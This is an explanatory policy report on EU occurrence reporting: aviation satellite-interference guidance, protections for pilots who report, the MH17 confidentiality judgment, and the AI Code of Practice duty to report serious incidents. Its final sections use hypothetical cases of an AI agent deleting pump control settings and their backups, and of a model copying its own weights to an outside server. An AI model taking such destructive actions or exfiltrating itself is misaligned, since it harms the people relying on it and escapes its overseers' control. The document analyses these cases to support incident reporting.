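The network therefore recommends that airlines be allowed to stop reporting jamming to the authority when it had no effect on safety. They should handle these cases internally and tell the authority that they are doing so. Air traffic services may cover all the aircraft affected by one harmless jamming event in a single report. But airlines should report every spoofing event, because spoofing still produces new effects, which can differ between aircraft types. Jamming that affected safety also remains reportable, for example if the crew had to break off a landing or the receiver did not recover after the aircraft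 left the area.

This seems a sensible use of analysts' time, but it makes the counts harder to interpret. A fall in reported jamming, such as the one in Latvia, can mean less jamming or less reporting by airlines. The automatic data can help show which, but it doesn't record what the crew experienced.

### What EASA told airlines to do

In the first bulletin, EASA recommended that crews tell air traffic control promptly about any interference, check their position with conventional radio beacons near the affected areas, and be ready to switch to a conventional landing procedure. It advised airlines not to choose an airport in an affected area as a destination or alternate if its only landing procedures depended on satellites. EASA also asked national authorities to keep the ground equipment for conventional landings fully operational, since crews could not switch to those procedures without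 it.

EASA has revised the bulletin four times. The first revision came in February 2023. The second came in November 2023, after more data from the analysts' network and open sources, and gave crews examples of spoofing symptoms (EASA, 2023). The third came in July 2024, after the reports of false terrain warnings and low-altitude spoofing.

The fourth revision came on 3 July 2026, and EASA (2026) attributes it to the analysis of recent occurrences and to the work of a joint task force with EUROCONTROL. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) is much more detailed than the bulletin of 2022. Airlines should now:

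- include interference in crews' regular ground training;
- check before a flight into an affected area that the backup navigation systems work and do not themselves depend on satellites;
- allow in the fuel plan for longer approaches and more time spent waiting to land;
- look for interference in the flight data they already record;
- report suspected spoofing, and jamming that carries a higher risk, to the aircraft's manufacturer.

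The bulletin also contains standard phrases for pilots and controllers, so that a crew can say over the radio what kind of interference it has met and what help it needs. It recommends that controllers watch more closely for aircraft that stray from their clearance, and that air traffic services regularly check whether they can still handle the same amount of traffic. It also recommends that manufacturers explain to airlines how to detect spoofing on their particular aircraft.

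None of this is binding. In both 2022 and 2026, EASA judged that the problem was not an "unsafe condition" that would justify a mandatory directive, though in 2026 it called the bulletin interim and left open the possibility of later directives. National authorities should ensure that airlines take the bulletin into account, but an airline that assesses the risk differently can depart from it.

In March 2025, after three years of advice, European aviation's crisis coordination group held an exercise on interference and found that air traffic services still differed widely in how they coordinated and responded. It recommended standard phrases, which appeared in the bulletin 16 months later. It also asked for common criteria for issuing and cancelling warnings to pilots.

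### From bulletins to an action plan

At a workshop with IATA in January 2024, more than 120 participants agreed to share data on interference, which in Europe would go through the occurrence reporting system and EASA's data programme, Data4Safety. EASA (2024) also recorded an agreement to keep a minimum network of conventional radio beacons as a backup. Governments had been closing these beacons to save money, and each closure leaves crews with fewer ways to check a doubtful position.

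In June 2025, ministers from 13 member states, including the Baltic countries, Germany and Italy, wrote to the EU's foreign policy chief to ask for immediate action on the interference. EASA and EUROCONTROL responded for civil aviation with the *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026). They assume that interference will persist for the foreseeable future, and aim to contain the threat for at least three years while engineers develop better equipment. For 2026, the plan includes minimum requirements for tools that monitor interference, common procedures for false terrain warnings and a study of cockpit tablets that would display interference on a map, like weather. Guidance for national contingency plans is due in 2027.

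Changes to equipment will take longer. EUROCAE, which writes technical standards for aviation equipment, is working on one that would require satellite receivers to recover once the aircraft has left the affected area. Failure to recover is also one of the events that the analysts' network asks crews to report, though it is unclear whether those reports led to the requirement. Public consultation on the standard is due to finish in 2026 or 2027, and existing aircraft will not benefit until their receivers are replaced or upgraded.

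The plan does not firmly assign responsibility for the proposal to track interference using aircraft's logs after a flight, and it gives no date for the coordinated response across the European network. According to Papageorgiou's *EASA-EUROCONTROL joint Action Plan for safe operations during GNSS interference* (2026), Florian Guillermet, EASA's executive director, believes that short-term measures such as raising pilots' awareness have so far mitigated the threat but that "more needs to be done". EASA's *Protecting the backbone of aviation* reports that a later workshop on the plan, with more than 100 experts, found broad agreement on the plan and on the need to extend it beyond the EU.

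### How information returns

A pilot who reported a false terrain warning in 2023 probably received no letter about the bulletin of 2024. If the system worked, she found the result in her next training course. Information from occurrence reports returns by several routes, some of them compulsory and some not:

| Who receives it | What they receive | How firm the arrangement is |
|---|---|---|
| Person who reported to an employer | The same news as other staff; no personal reply | Covered by the duty towards staff |
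| Person who reported directly to an authority | Analysis and follow-up of the report | Recital only, "where applicable and when possible" |
| Employees and contractors | Analysis and follow-up of occurrences that led to action | Regular duty on the employer, Article 13(3) |
| Authorities in other member states | Full access to the repository, and urgent safety information | Duty, Articles 9 and 10 |
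| Other airlines and manufacturers, on request | Selected data, often anonymised | Contact point decides, Article 11 |
| All airlines, without a request | Bulletins, the weekly list of affected regions, workshops | EASA's practice |
| The public | Yearly national review with totals, trends and action taken | Duty on each member state, Article 13(11) |
| The public | Anonymised reports and risk analyses | Optional for member states, Article 13(12) |

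Other airlines depend heavily on EASA's decisions to publish warnings. Articles 9 to 14 set detailed rules for requesting data from the repository, but they do not oblige anyone to warn the whole industry about a hazard. EASA chose to issue the bulletin on satellite navigation and to keep revising it. For an airline that had not yet met any interference, the bulletin was far more useful than the right to request data, because the airline would hardly have known what to ask for.

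Companies also exchange information outside the repository. An airline that reports spoofing to the manufacturer can get instructions for that type of aircraft, which the manufacturer can also give to every other airline that flies it. Air traffic services collect crews' radio reports and publish warnings for later flights, often long before an analyst reads a written report.

The public gets the least detail. Each member state must publish a safety review at least once a year, and EASA must include results of the joint analysis in its own annual review. The 2025 edition, which covers 2024, focuses on accidents and aviation serious incidents. EASA counted three fatal accidents in European commercial air transport that year, which killed three people, and more than 7.7 million flights. Passengers can learn how safe flying is, but not which airline had the most runway incursions.

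### Backlogs, gaps and the problem of proof

The satellite case shows that a reporting system can be overloaded by reports of the same problem. Authorities have to register, score and follow up every report, even if it is the 700th about jamming over the same stretch of sea, and a spoofing report with a new symptom can easily be overlooked. The analysts' guidance should reduce this risk for jamming, but it came after the burden had built up, and it works only because automatic data can replace the missing reports. No automatic data can replace reports about crew fatigue or a confusing chart.

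The data is also uneven, because each member state decides whether to demand every voluntary report. Two countries with equally safe airlines can therefore send very different numbers of reports to the repository. Other useful data is held outside the repository, and at the January 2024 workshop EASA and IATA wanted to connect IATA's flight data and EUROCONTROL's collection of incident reports with the European reports. More than a year later, the crisis exercise still showed a need for more standardised reporting of interference.

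It is even harder to show that the repository prevents accidents. The Commission's evaluation credited the regulation with contributing to better safety, but fatal accidents are too rare for the yearly figures to prove it. Suppose the repository cut Europe's average from four fatal accidents a year to three. Chance alone typically moves the yearly number up or down by about two, so the benefit would be too small to detect in any single year. It would be easier to see over ten years, but aircraft, training and air traffic control would have improved as well, and nobody could say how much of the difference came from the reports.

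There is some more modest evidence. For satellite navigation, a revised bulletin, and then new training and radio phrases, can be traced back to reports of new types of event. But no one can identify a collision that these changes prevented. The rules also make independent checks difficult. They limit access, and under recital 20 of the EU rules, nobody should use the exchanged information to set benchmarks for safety performance. This rules out the most obvious test, checking whether airlines that report more go on to have fewer accidents.

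## How aviation protects the person who reports: Denmark, the 2014 rules and the RTL judgment

In the hypothetical runway incursion, nobody could have traced the wrong turn to a confusing chart if the captain and the first officer had kept quiet. The captain had to describe his own mistake, and he might well have feared for his job or his licence. Articles 15 and 16 of Regulation 376/2014 deal with that fear. Denmark passed a stricter law 13 years earlier, before the EU had any general rules on aviation occurrence reporting.

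### Denmark's law of 2001

In 2001 the Danish parliament passed a law that made incident reporting compulsory. In return, the law gave pilots and air traffic controllers strict immunity from penalties for reporting a mistake, guaranteed that their reports would stay confidential, and made any breach of that guarantee an offence. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes the law, drawing on an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company.

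The law took effect in August 2001. According to a conference paper published by ICAO, the authorities could not lawfully disclose the reports and could use them only for analysis to improve aviation safety. They also could not prosecute people based on their own reports. The system covered flight operations, technical faults and airports as well as air traffic control.

The same paper recorded "a clear improvement in reporting" after two years. Dekker and Laursen (2007), writing in a patient safety magazine, claimed more broadly that every system that had moved to confidentiality had seen a huge increase in reports, and cited Nørbjerg as part of their evidence.

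A large increase in reports soon after such a law is good evidence that people had been holding reports back, because controllers do not suddenly make many times more mistakes. It is weaker evidence that immunity alone caused the increase. Denmark introduced the duty to report, the secrecy and the immunity together, and there was no comparison with a similar country that had not made the reform. Dekker and Laursen's claim also covers only systems that made the change, and people are more likely to write about successful reforms.

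Totals can also mislead about what people report. Suppose a control centre receives 20 reports a year of aircraft coming too close together and 10 about everything else. After a reform, it receives 60 of the first kind and 600 of the rest. The total has risen 22-fold, but reports of the most dangerous events have only tripled. The centre knows far more about its small problems, which may be just what it needs, but the total doesn't show that flying has become safer.

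### Confidentiality under the 2014 regulation

Under the general EU rule in Article 15, member states, organisations and EASA must ensure the "appropriate confidentiality" of what reporters tell them. They may not use or release reports to assign blame, or for any purpose other than maintaining or improving aviation safety. The airline could not, for example, consult the captain's report when choosing which pilots to make redundant.

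Within the airline, Article 16 normally lets only the people who handle reports see personal details such as the captain's name. Other staff may see them only where this is "absolutely necessary" to investigate an occurrence. The safety office might have to name the captain to the rostering department to find out how long he had been on duty. It can share the rest of the account within the company without his name.

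The official databases leave out personal details, but that does not make the reports anonymous. The European Union distinguishes between a "disidentified" report, which contains no personal data such as names and addresses, and an anonymised report, which also leaves out the organisation's name and any other detail from which somebody could infer who the people were. The databases only have to hold disidentified reports, which still include the call sign and the date. Anyone with the airline's roster could use those to work out who was in command on 1 March. The restrictions on access to the databases therefore protect the captain more than the removal of the name does.

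### Prosecution, licences and employers

Article 16(6) bars member states from starting proceedings over "unpremeditated or inadvertent infringements of the law" that they know of only because somebody reported them. If the captain broke a rule by crossing the stop line, and the authority learned this only from occurrence reports, it should not start proceedings against him. If an inspector in the control tower also saw the aircraft cross, the authority has another source, and Article 16(6) no longer applies.

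The rule is also "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law". In recital 43, EU lawmakers recognise that fear of self-incrimination may stop people from reporting, but say the regulation should not interfere unduly with national justice systems. A country whose criminal code punishes careless endangerment of aircraft may still be able to prosecute an honest mistake. This is the largest difference from the Danish law, which barred prosecution based on the report.

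In disciplinary or administrative proceedings, such as a case to suspend the captain's licence, Article 16(7) bars the authority from using information from occurrence reports against the reporter or anyone the reports mention. The authority would have to prove its case from radar recordings or other evidence. Member states may extend this protection to civil and criminal proceedings, but they do not have to. If a passenger had broken an arm when the second airliner climbed away and then sued, national law would decide whether the captain's report could be used in court.

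Under Article 16(9), a company must not subject its staff or contractors to "any prejudice" on the basis of information in a report that they made or that mentions them. The wording is broad enough to cover a lost promotion or unpleasant night shifts as well as dismissal. Prejudice is hard to prove, however, because an airline that denies promotion to a captain who filed a report can say that another candidate was better, and the regulation does not require it to show that the report played no part.

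The regulation also allows authorities to take any action necessary for safety, despite its protections. In recital 36, EU lawmakers apply the same principle to safety culture. Extra simulator training for the captain would be a necessary safety action if he needs the practice, but he may experience it as a punishment. The regulation does not set a test for distinguishing safety actions from punishments.

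The officials who assess the reports also have reason to fear prosecution. Suppose an analyst at the authority had rated the first officer's warning about the chart as harmless, and a collision followed. In recital 41, the European Union asks member states not to prosecute such officials over decisions that were reasonable on the information available at the time, even if they later prove wrong. Article 16 contains no equivalent rule, so the analyst has less protection than the captain.

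### When the protection ends

The protections against prosecution, use of the report in proceedings and retaliation do not apply in two situations. The first is wilful misconduct. The second is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure to take the care evidently required, where this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. A prosecutor or employer relying on the second exception must show all of these elements, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

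The captain who got lost in the rain keeps his protection, but a captain who saw the stop line and crossed it to avoid losing his take-off slot would not. It is less clear whether a captain would keep it if he was reading a private message on his phone while taxiing towards an active runway. The risk was obvious and he ignored it, but his lawyer would argue that a few seconds' distraction is a common human failing, not a "profound failure of professional responsibility".

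Just culture, as defined in Article 2, protects people for actions and decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. An instructor with 20 years at the airport might therefore get less leeway than a captain on his first visit.

People must report within 72 hours, but others decide later whether their conduct is protected. The regulation has no general rule on who decides. In a dispute over discipline, the employer will usually judge first. Member states may remove the uncertainty, at least for prosecutions, by applying the ban in Article 16(6) without the two exceptions. They may also keep or introduce stronger protection in general, so a country can go as far as Denmark did in 2001.

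### Company rules and the national complaints body

Under Article 16(11), every organisation must adopt internal rules that describe how it guarantees just culture, in particular the ban on retaliation. It must consult staff representatives first but does not need their agreement, so an airline can adopt a definition of gross negligence that its pilots' union considers too broad.

Each member state must designate a body responsible for the protections, and this body can ask to review a company's rules before they take effect. Employees and contractors can complain to it about alleged breaches, and nobody may penalise them for complaining. They can also inform the European Commission. If the airline retaliated, the captain could therefore complain outside the company.

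It is less clear what the body can do for him. It advises the relevant national authorities on remedies or penalties "where appropriate", but the regulation itself does not empower it to reinstate him or award him money. Member states must set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and recital 51 also mentions misuse of protected information and prejudicial treatment of reporters. An airline's risk therefore depends on national law and on how readily the national authorities act.

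Member states had to report to the Commission on how they applied Article 16, including the work of these bodies, by 15 May 2019, and must do so every five years after that. The regulation does not require anyone to publish these reports, which makes it hard for a pilot to find out how earlier complainants fared.

### Do pilots trust it?

In an online survey of 539 European-based pilots, 84% trusted their airline's just culture, but 33% said they had failed to report safety information to their airline's safety management system or had under-reported it. In an earlier survey of Australian-based pilots, 57% trusted their airline's just culture and 53% said they had not reported or had under-reported safety information.

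The surveys cannot establish that the law caused the difference, although European law recognises just culture and the rules for the Australian pilots did not do so in the same way. Researchers carried out the surveys at different times, the airlines differed in other ways, and pilots with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Separating the effect of the law from other factors would require a comparison within one country before and after a change in the law, and even the Danish case does not fully isolate that effect.

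The European figures also suggest that fear is only part of the explanation. If the 84% who trusted their airline and the 33% who admitted to missing or incomplete reports are both shares of all 539 pilots, then at least 17% of the pilots were in both groups. That is at least half of those who admitted to missing or incomplete reports. Some may have thought an event too trivial for another form at the end of a long day. Others may have trusted the airline in principle but not wanted the safety office to read about their own embarrassing mistake.

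Dekker and Laursen describe a consensus that fear of retribution hampers reporting. It may come from a direct superior, someone else in the organisation or an outside agency. Articles 15 and 16 address all three sources to some degree. Criminal proceedings are the hardest to rule out, and scholars have long argued that the prospect of them strongly deters people from reporting and from cooperating with safety investigations.

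### How a report can reach a prosecutor

Article 15(4) requires aviation authorities and judicial authorities to agree in advance how they will cooperate. These arrangements must balance the administration of justice against the need to keep safety information coming in. The Dutch arrangement is unusually easy to follow because the Public Prosecution Service set it out in its *Instruction with regard to criminal investigation and prosecution of civil aviation occurrences* (2020).

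In the Netherlands, reports go to the Aviation Occurrence Analysis Bureau, part of the transport inspectorate. The bureau forwards a report to prosecutors if it suspects intent or gross negligence, and it regularly discusses the selection criteria with a national aviation prosecutor. Dutch civil servants can normally be required to tell prosecutors what they know about criminal offences, but the arrangement exempts the bureau's staff. A prosecutor therefore cannot simply request the whole database and search it for crimes.

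A prosecutor who has a report can use it as "steering information" to decide whether to investigate and where to look, but not as evidence against the person who wrote it. The Public Prosecution Service derives this limit from the Saunders judgment of the European Court of Human Rights (1996), which bars the state from using statements it compelled a person to make as evidence in a criminal case against that person. A report that a pilot must make by law is a compelled statement of this kind.

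This gives the captain only limited protection. If he reports that he was looking at his phone, the prosecutor can't read that sentence out in court but can request his phone records. Prosecutors can also use the report as evidence against other people, such as the first officer if the captain writes that she told him to keep going. Article 16(7) would stop an authority from using the same sentence in a case about her licence, but it covers criminal cases only where a member state has chosen to extend it to them.

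The reasoning also leaves voluntary reporters in a weaker position. Nobody compelled the first officer to write about the chart in February, so the argument from Saunders applies poorly to her. The instruction's section on prosecutions mentions the ban on using reports as evidence, but only for mandatory reports.

Dutch policy is milder than these gaps suggest. Prosecutors in principle bring cases only over accidents, aviation serious incidents, serious endangerment and systematic breaches, and only where intent or gross negligence caused them. For an isolated breach, they may offer a settlement, which the pilot pays to avoid prosecution. They cannot offer one for an inadvertent breach they know of solely from an occurrence report, but they can if they also have an anonymous tip or the results of a routine inspection. According to the Public Prosecution Service, prosecutions for inadvertent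 breaches after a failed settlement occur only in recreational flying and small commercial operations, not at the large airlines.

### RTL and the reports on Ukrainian airspace

Secrecy protects people who report occurrences, but it can also keep the public from learning what a government knew. On 17 July 2014, a missile of Russian origin brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. In January 2018, the Dutch media companies RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws asked the Dutch government for information about the disaster, including the 2014 reports relating to Ukraine in ECCAIRS, the shared reporting software.

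According to the text of the later judgment on BAILII, a free online library of case law, the infrastructure minister then searched the Dutch database and found three reports on occurrences in Ukrainian airspace in 2014. He did not ask whether other member states had stored more. He refused to release the three, citing first the EU regulation and later also a Dutch law under which data from occurrence reports "are not made public". If any of the reports had warned of danger to airliners before 17 July, the public would have had a strong interest in knowing who had read it and what they did about it.

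RTL lost in the district court in 2019 and appealed to the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court. RTL accepted that the EU had set special confidentiality rules for aviation but denied that they amounted to a total ban on disclosure. Article 15 requires "appropriate" confidentiality, which sounds like a matter of degree. RTL also argued that, even if these rules displaced the ordinary Dutch law on access to documents, freedom of expression required an exception for the press in a matter of such public importance.

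The Council of State had doubts about the word "appropriate" and referred the case to the EU Court of Justice. It asked, in essence, whether Article 15 allows a national rule that bars disclosure of any information from occurrence reports. On 18 January 2024, the Court ruled that it does. It held that neither the public "nor even a media undertaking" has a right of access to information that national authorities hold on an occurrence, "in any form".

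The Court held that the duty of confidentiality covers everything the authorities collect or draw up about an occurrence, including their analysis and the action they plan. Advocate General Collins (2023), whose opinion in *RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws* advised the Court, had read the scope in the same way. The Court read the word "appropriate" as describing the measures that authorities take to safeguard confidentiality, not as limiting the confidentiality itself.

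The Court also looked at the rest of the regulation. Article 20 removes the central repository from the EU's general rules on public access to documents, and other aviation laws contain similar limits. Confidentiality was therefore a "central and necessary element" of the system, and the Court thought it strict enough to rule out using the information for any other purpose.

The Court accepted that this restricts freedom of information, which Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. Such a restriction is lawful only if it is clearly defined by law, leaves the essence of the right intact, and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The judges found that the law was clear and that it left the essence of the right intact, because journalists could still seek the same information from other sources. In assessing proportionality, they relied on the fact that member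 states may publish anonymised reports, courts may disclose certain details of accidents under national law, and safety investigators must publish their final reports.

### Was the Court right?

The case for the judgment is that, under a flat rule of confidentiality, a reporter knows in advance how his report will be treated. If the Court had instead ordered authorities to weigh each request and release reports where the public interest was strong enough, the captain would have had to guess, on the evening of 1 March, how an official or a judge might weigh his report five years later, and how well somebody would redact it. His call sign and the date would be enough for a newspaper to find him. The Court similarly noted that confidentiality duties may be necessary to maintain the trust of people who must supply information. It had already accepted such duties in financial supervision.

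That argument is weaker for the reports RTL wanted. A report about danger in Ukrainian airspace may describe no mistake by the person who filed it. Releasing an anonymised version might embarrass the ministry but would probably not deter pilots from reporting later hazards. EU lawmakers must have thought some publication is compatible with trust, since Article 13(12) allows states to publish anonymised reports. The judgment does not examine whether a right to anonymised copies would have protected reporters just as well.

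The Court's proportionality argument also depends on the authorities being willing to publish. That is reasonable when the reports concern an airline, because the authority has little to hide, but less reassuring when they bear on what the government itself knew. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Disaster involving flight MH17* (2024), a press release on the judgment, describes disclosure as possible "at the initiative and under the control" of the authorities or courts. A minister can therefore choose not to publish without breaking the regulation.

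Dutch members of parliament met the same obstacle. They asked the minister to show them the three reports, confidentially if necessary, and to state when each one was filed and shared abroad. In answers published by the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2024), the minister cited the pending court case and the regulation. The Council of State ruled on 12 February 2025. In August 2025, more than seven years after RTL's request, officials were still preparing answers to parliamentary questions about warnings over Ukraine, according to a note by the Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management (2025).

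RTL's argument from press freedom has also become harder to make. In a separate case, RTL, the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper de Volkskrant complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the government had refused to release other MH17 papers. DutchNews' *Government can keep MH17 cabinet papers secret, court rules* (2026) reports that the judges rejected the complaint and said they would force disclosure only in "very special circumstances". The case did not concern occurrence reports, but it makes the human rights court less likely to give journalists the exception that the EU court refused.

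The Court's suggestion that journalists use other sources is more practical for events at home than for those in a war zone. Anyone with a suitable radio can listen to pilots and controllers. LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, announced in *Publication of occurrence on 18 January 2020* that it would no longer ask the media to stop broadcasting recordings of these conversations. It also publishes its own investigations of occurrences, while stressing that it wants to maintain an open reporting culture among its staff. LVNL evidently believes that controllers will keep reporting even if the public can read what the investigators found. Publishing the investigations is LVNL's own choice, however, and gives nobody a right to the occurrence reports behind them.

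## The Code's serious-incident commitment, measure by measure

Commitment 9 of the safety and security chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out four measures for reporting serious incidents. They rely on a single definition in the AI Act, which covers only events that have already caused harm. EU aviation rules instead give pilots a list of dozens of reportable events, most of which need not involve any harm.

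### The four harms

Point 49 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, counts an incident or malfunction of an AI system as serious if it causes, directly or indirectly, at least one of four harms:

- "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health". For example, an assistant for nurses recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, and the patient dies or spends a month in intensive care.
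- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". Critical infrastructure means the facilities, networks and equipment that essential services depend on. An AI agent that wrecked the equipment of an electricity grid would qualify.
- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". For example, software that screens loan applications rejects people because of their ethnic origin.
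- "serious harm to property or the environment". For example, an agent deletes the only copy of a company's records, or a control program empties a chemical tank into a river.

The word "irreversible" makes the rule on infrastructure narrow. If an agent shuts down an emergency call line for six hours before staff restore it, the disruption is serious but not irreversible. A strict reading would exclude even a wrecked power station, because somebody can rebuild it. It is more workable to treat a disruption as irreversible once the operator has to replace equipment or has lost data for good. If a caller dies because nobody answers, the event qualifies anyway because of the death.

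The rule on fundamental rights is very wide because it is the only one without the word "serious". Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so on a literal reading one unlawfully leaked medical file is a serious incident. If a model answered a billion requests a day and infringed somebody's rights in one of every ten million, its developer would have 100 serious incidents to report every day.

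The European Commission's 2025 draft guidance on Article 73, the separate duty for high-risk systems, is narrower. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, interference with fundamental rights is reportable under the draft only if it happens on a large scale, and the examples come from recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics. Both duties use the same definition, so it would be odd if a single leaked file counted for a chatbot developer but not for a bank with a credit-scoring system.

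### What "indirectly" covers

Much of the harm a language model can do happens through a person's actions. The model gives a wrong dose and a nurse injects it, or it writes a convincing fake invoice and a clerk pays it. If the definition covered only direct harm, a developer could nearly always blame the last person involved.

It is harder to see where the causal chain ends. Suppose a model summarises a bridge inspection and omits a crack, an engineer relies on the summary, the city postpones the repair, and two years later the bridge collapses and kills people. Both the model's omission and the engineer's decision not to read the full inspection contributed to the deaths. The definition sets no minimum for how much the model must have contributed. A cautious developer would report the collapse, but one that wanted to avoid attention could argue that the engineer's decision broke the chain.

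Several AI systems can also cause harm together. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents*, critics who answered the Commission's consultation on the draft Article 73 guidance object that it assumes a single system, a single failure and a simple line of causation. Purchasing agents from two developers could bid against each other until a hospital's supplier runs out of money, without either agent malfunctioning. The Code covers such cases slightly better, because a signatory has to report if the "involvement" of its model led to the harm, even if other models were involved too. However, each developer would see only its own half of the exchange, and might reasonably conclude that the other agent was to blame.

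### A definition for systems and a duty on model makers

The AI Act distinguishes between models, which are components that companies can build into many products, and systems, which are working products such as chatbots. Article 3(49) covers incidents involving an AI system, but Article 55 makes the model's developer responsible for reporting.

An invented case shows the difficulty. A software firm in Ghent builds a maintenance assistant on a signatory's model and sells it to a water company. On 5 May, an engineer there tells the assistant to clear out old files, and it deletes the pumps' control settings and their backups. The pumps run dry and burn out, and two towns have no running water for four days. The AI system that malfunctioned is the Ghent firm's product, and the signatory has never heard of the water company.

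The European Commission's *Recital 115* closes most of this gap. The developer should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", and the water company was using the model, though through somebody else's product. The Code likewise refers to the model's involvement throughout.

Recital 115 also mentions development, which fits the definition less well. If a model did damage during training, its developer could argue that it was not yet part of an AI system. That argument would be weak for a model with access to tools, because the Act's definition of an AI system covers any machine-based system that infers how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Whether the duty covers unreleased models at all is a separate question, which the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 made urgent.

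### Cybersecurity breaches and stolen weights

Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity, but under Measure 9.3 of the Code, signatories have five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

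The Code's glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of the weights or associated assets from their secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. The definition therefore probably covers both an intruder who opened the files without copying them and a model that sent its own weights to an outside server.

A developer might object that none of this is in the Act, and under the glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation of the Code. On this reading, Measure 9.3 only sets deadlines for events that are already serious incidents, so a theft of weights counts only if it leads to one of the four harms. Even on this reading, the developer might have to report the theft, because the weights may be its most valuable asset and losing control of them could be serious harm to property.

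The better reading is that signatories promise to report every serious breach in which their model was involved. Measure 9.3 lists such breaches as a separate outcome, alongside deaths and damaged infrastructure. In recital (i), signatories also agree to interpret the chapter in light of its objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Given that objective, letting a developer stay silent about a stolen model until a criminal had used it to hurt someone would make little sense.

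Developers that have not signed the Code can more easily adopt the narrow reading, because they have to do only what Article 55 requires. Recital 115 mentions model theft, but under the separate duty to protect the model against attack.

The phrase "involvement of their model" in Measure 9.3 also fits poorly when a thief steals the weights with an employee's password, because the model takes no part in the breach. The drafters probably wanted to cover this case too, since the glossary includes theft by an "unauthorised actor".

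### How signatories look for incidents

The water company's engineers would probably call the Ghent firm first, and the Ghent firm might spend days searching its own code for the fault. Measure 9.1 therefore requires the developer to look for incidents itself. It must consider the methods the Code suggests for monitoring a model after release, and review other sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Someone reading the local newspaper might notice that the water company blamed an "AI assistant" and ask which model it used.

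Signatories must also make it easier for others to report to them or to the AI Office. These include companies that modify the model or build products on it, users and other third parties. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes this as enabling these parties to report "through clear channels". The Code's wording is weaker, because signatories have to inform third parties of direct reporting channels only "if available". A signatory without one could therefore argue that it had nothing to tell them.

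The Ghent firm has no duty of its own under the Code, so if it wanted to hide the deleted settings from its customers, the developer might never see the logs.

In recital (j), Samwald and colleagues give a practical reason for preparing in advance. Information about the events leading to a serious incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten by the time the developer hears of the harm. If the developer deletes records of the model's outputs after a few days, nobody will be able to establish on 11 May what the model did on 5 May. Signatories therefore need to record relevant information before anything goes wrong, although the Code sets no minimum period for keeping ordinary logs.

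### The nine items of information

Measure 9.2 lists what a signatory must record and report. The first seven items belong in the first report. The last two may follow later. For the water company, the entries might look like this:

| Item | Example entry | First report? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | 5 to 9 May | Yes |
| 2. Harm and who suffered it | Two towns without water; three pumps destroyed | Yes |
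| 3. Chain of events | Request to clear old files; settings deleted; pumps ran dry | Yes |
| 4. Model involved | Name and version | Yes |
| 5. Material on the model's involvement | Log of the assistant's commands | Yes |
| 6. The signatory's response | Deletion commands now need a person's approval | Yes |
| 7. What the authorities should do | Warn other users of the assistant | Yes |
| 8. Root cause analysis | Why the model took the settings for old files, and which safeguard failed | No |
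| 9. Patterns found in monitoring | Similar deletions elsewhere that staff stopped in time | No |

Signatories provide all this "to the best of their knowledge". If they do not yet have an item, they record that in the report rather than delay it. They may redact information only to the extent that other EU law requires, for example to protect the personal data of the engineer who gave the instruction. The level of detail depends on the severity of the incident.

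The root cause analysis has to cover the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. This is a demanding standard for a language model. An airline can establish that a chart's labels overlapped, but the developer may find only that the model deletes the settings in three of 100 repetitions of the same request, without knowing why. The Code does not define how deep the analysis must go.

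Item 7 is useful because the developer may know better than the AI Office who else is in danger. But the list includes nothing like the risk rating that accompanies every aviation report and that the authority must check, so the AI Office has to judge from the description how bad the event could have been.

Signatories must also investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents and use the findings to assess systemic risk. If an incident makes it likely that one of their models poses unacceptable risks, they must review their whole safety framework, the document that describes how they manage such risks. This also applies to serious incidents and near misses involving "similar models", including competitors' models, but a company can consider only the incidents it hears about.

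### The deadlines

The time for the first report depends on the kind of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

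| Later reports | Due |
|---|---|
| Updates while the incident is unresolved | At least every four weeks after the first report |
| Final report | 60 days after the incident is resolved |

Each deadline for the first report runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved. If the developer learns from the Ghent firm's logs on 11 May that the model issued the deletion command, it must report by 13 May and send an update by 10 June. If it resolves the incident on 20 June, the final report is due by 19 August.

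The limits of two, ten and 15 days match those for high-risk systems under Article 73. The drafters added the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. They did not carry over Article 73's two-day limit for widespread infringements, so the ordinary 15-day limit applies to those. They also expressly included mental health in the definition, so if a user's long conversations with a chatbot led to a severe psychiatric crisis, the developer could not argue that the definition covered only bodily injury.

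Urgency explains the reporting deadlines better than severity does, though the Future of Life Institute says they depend on severity. A signatory has ten days to report a death but two to report ruined pumps. A faulty agent that ruins one water company's pumps may be running at a dozen others, and stolen weights can spread within hours. But urgency doesn't easily justify the ten days for a death, because a model that gives dangerous medical advice can also harm the next patient.

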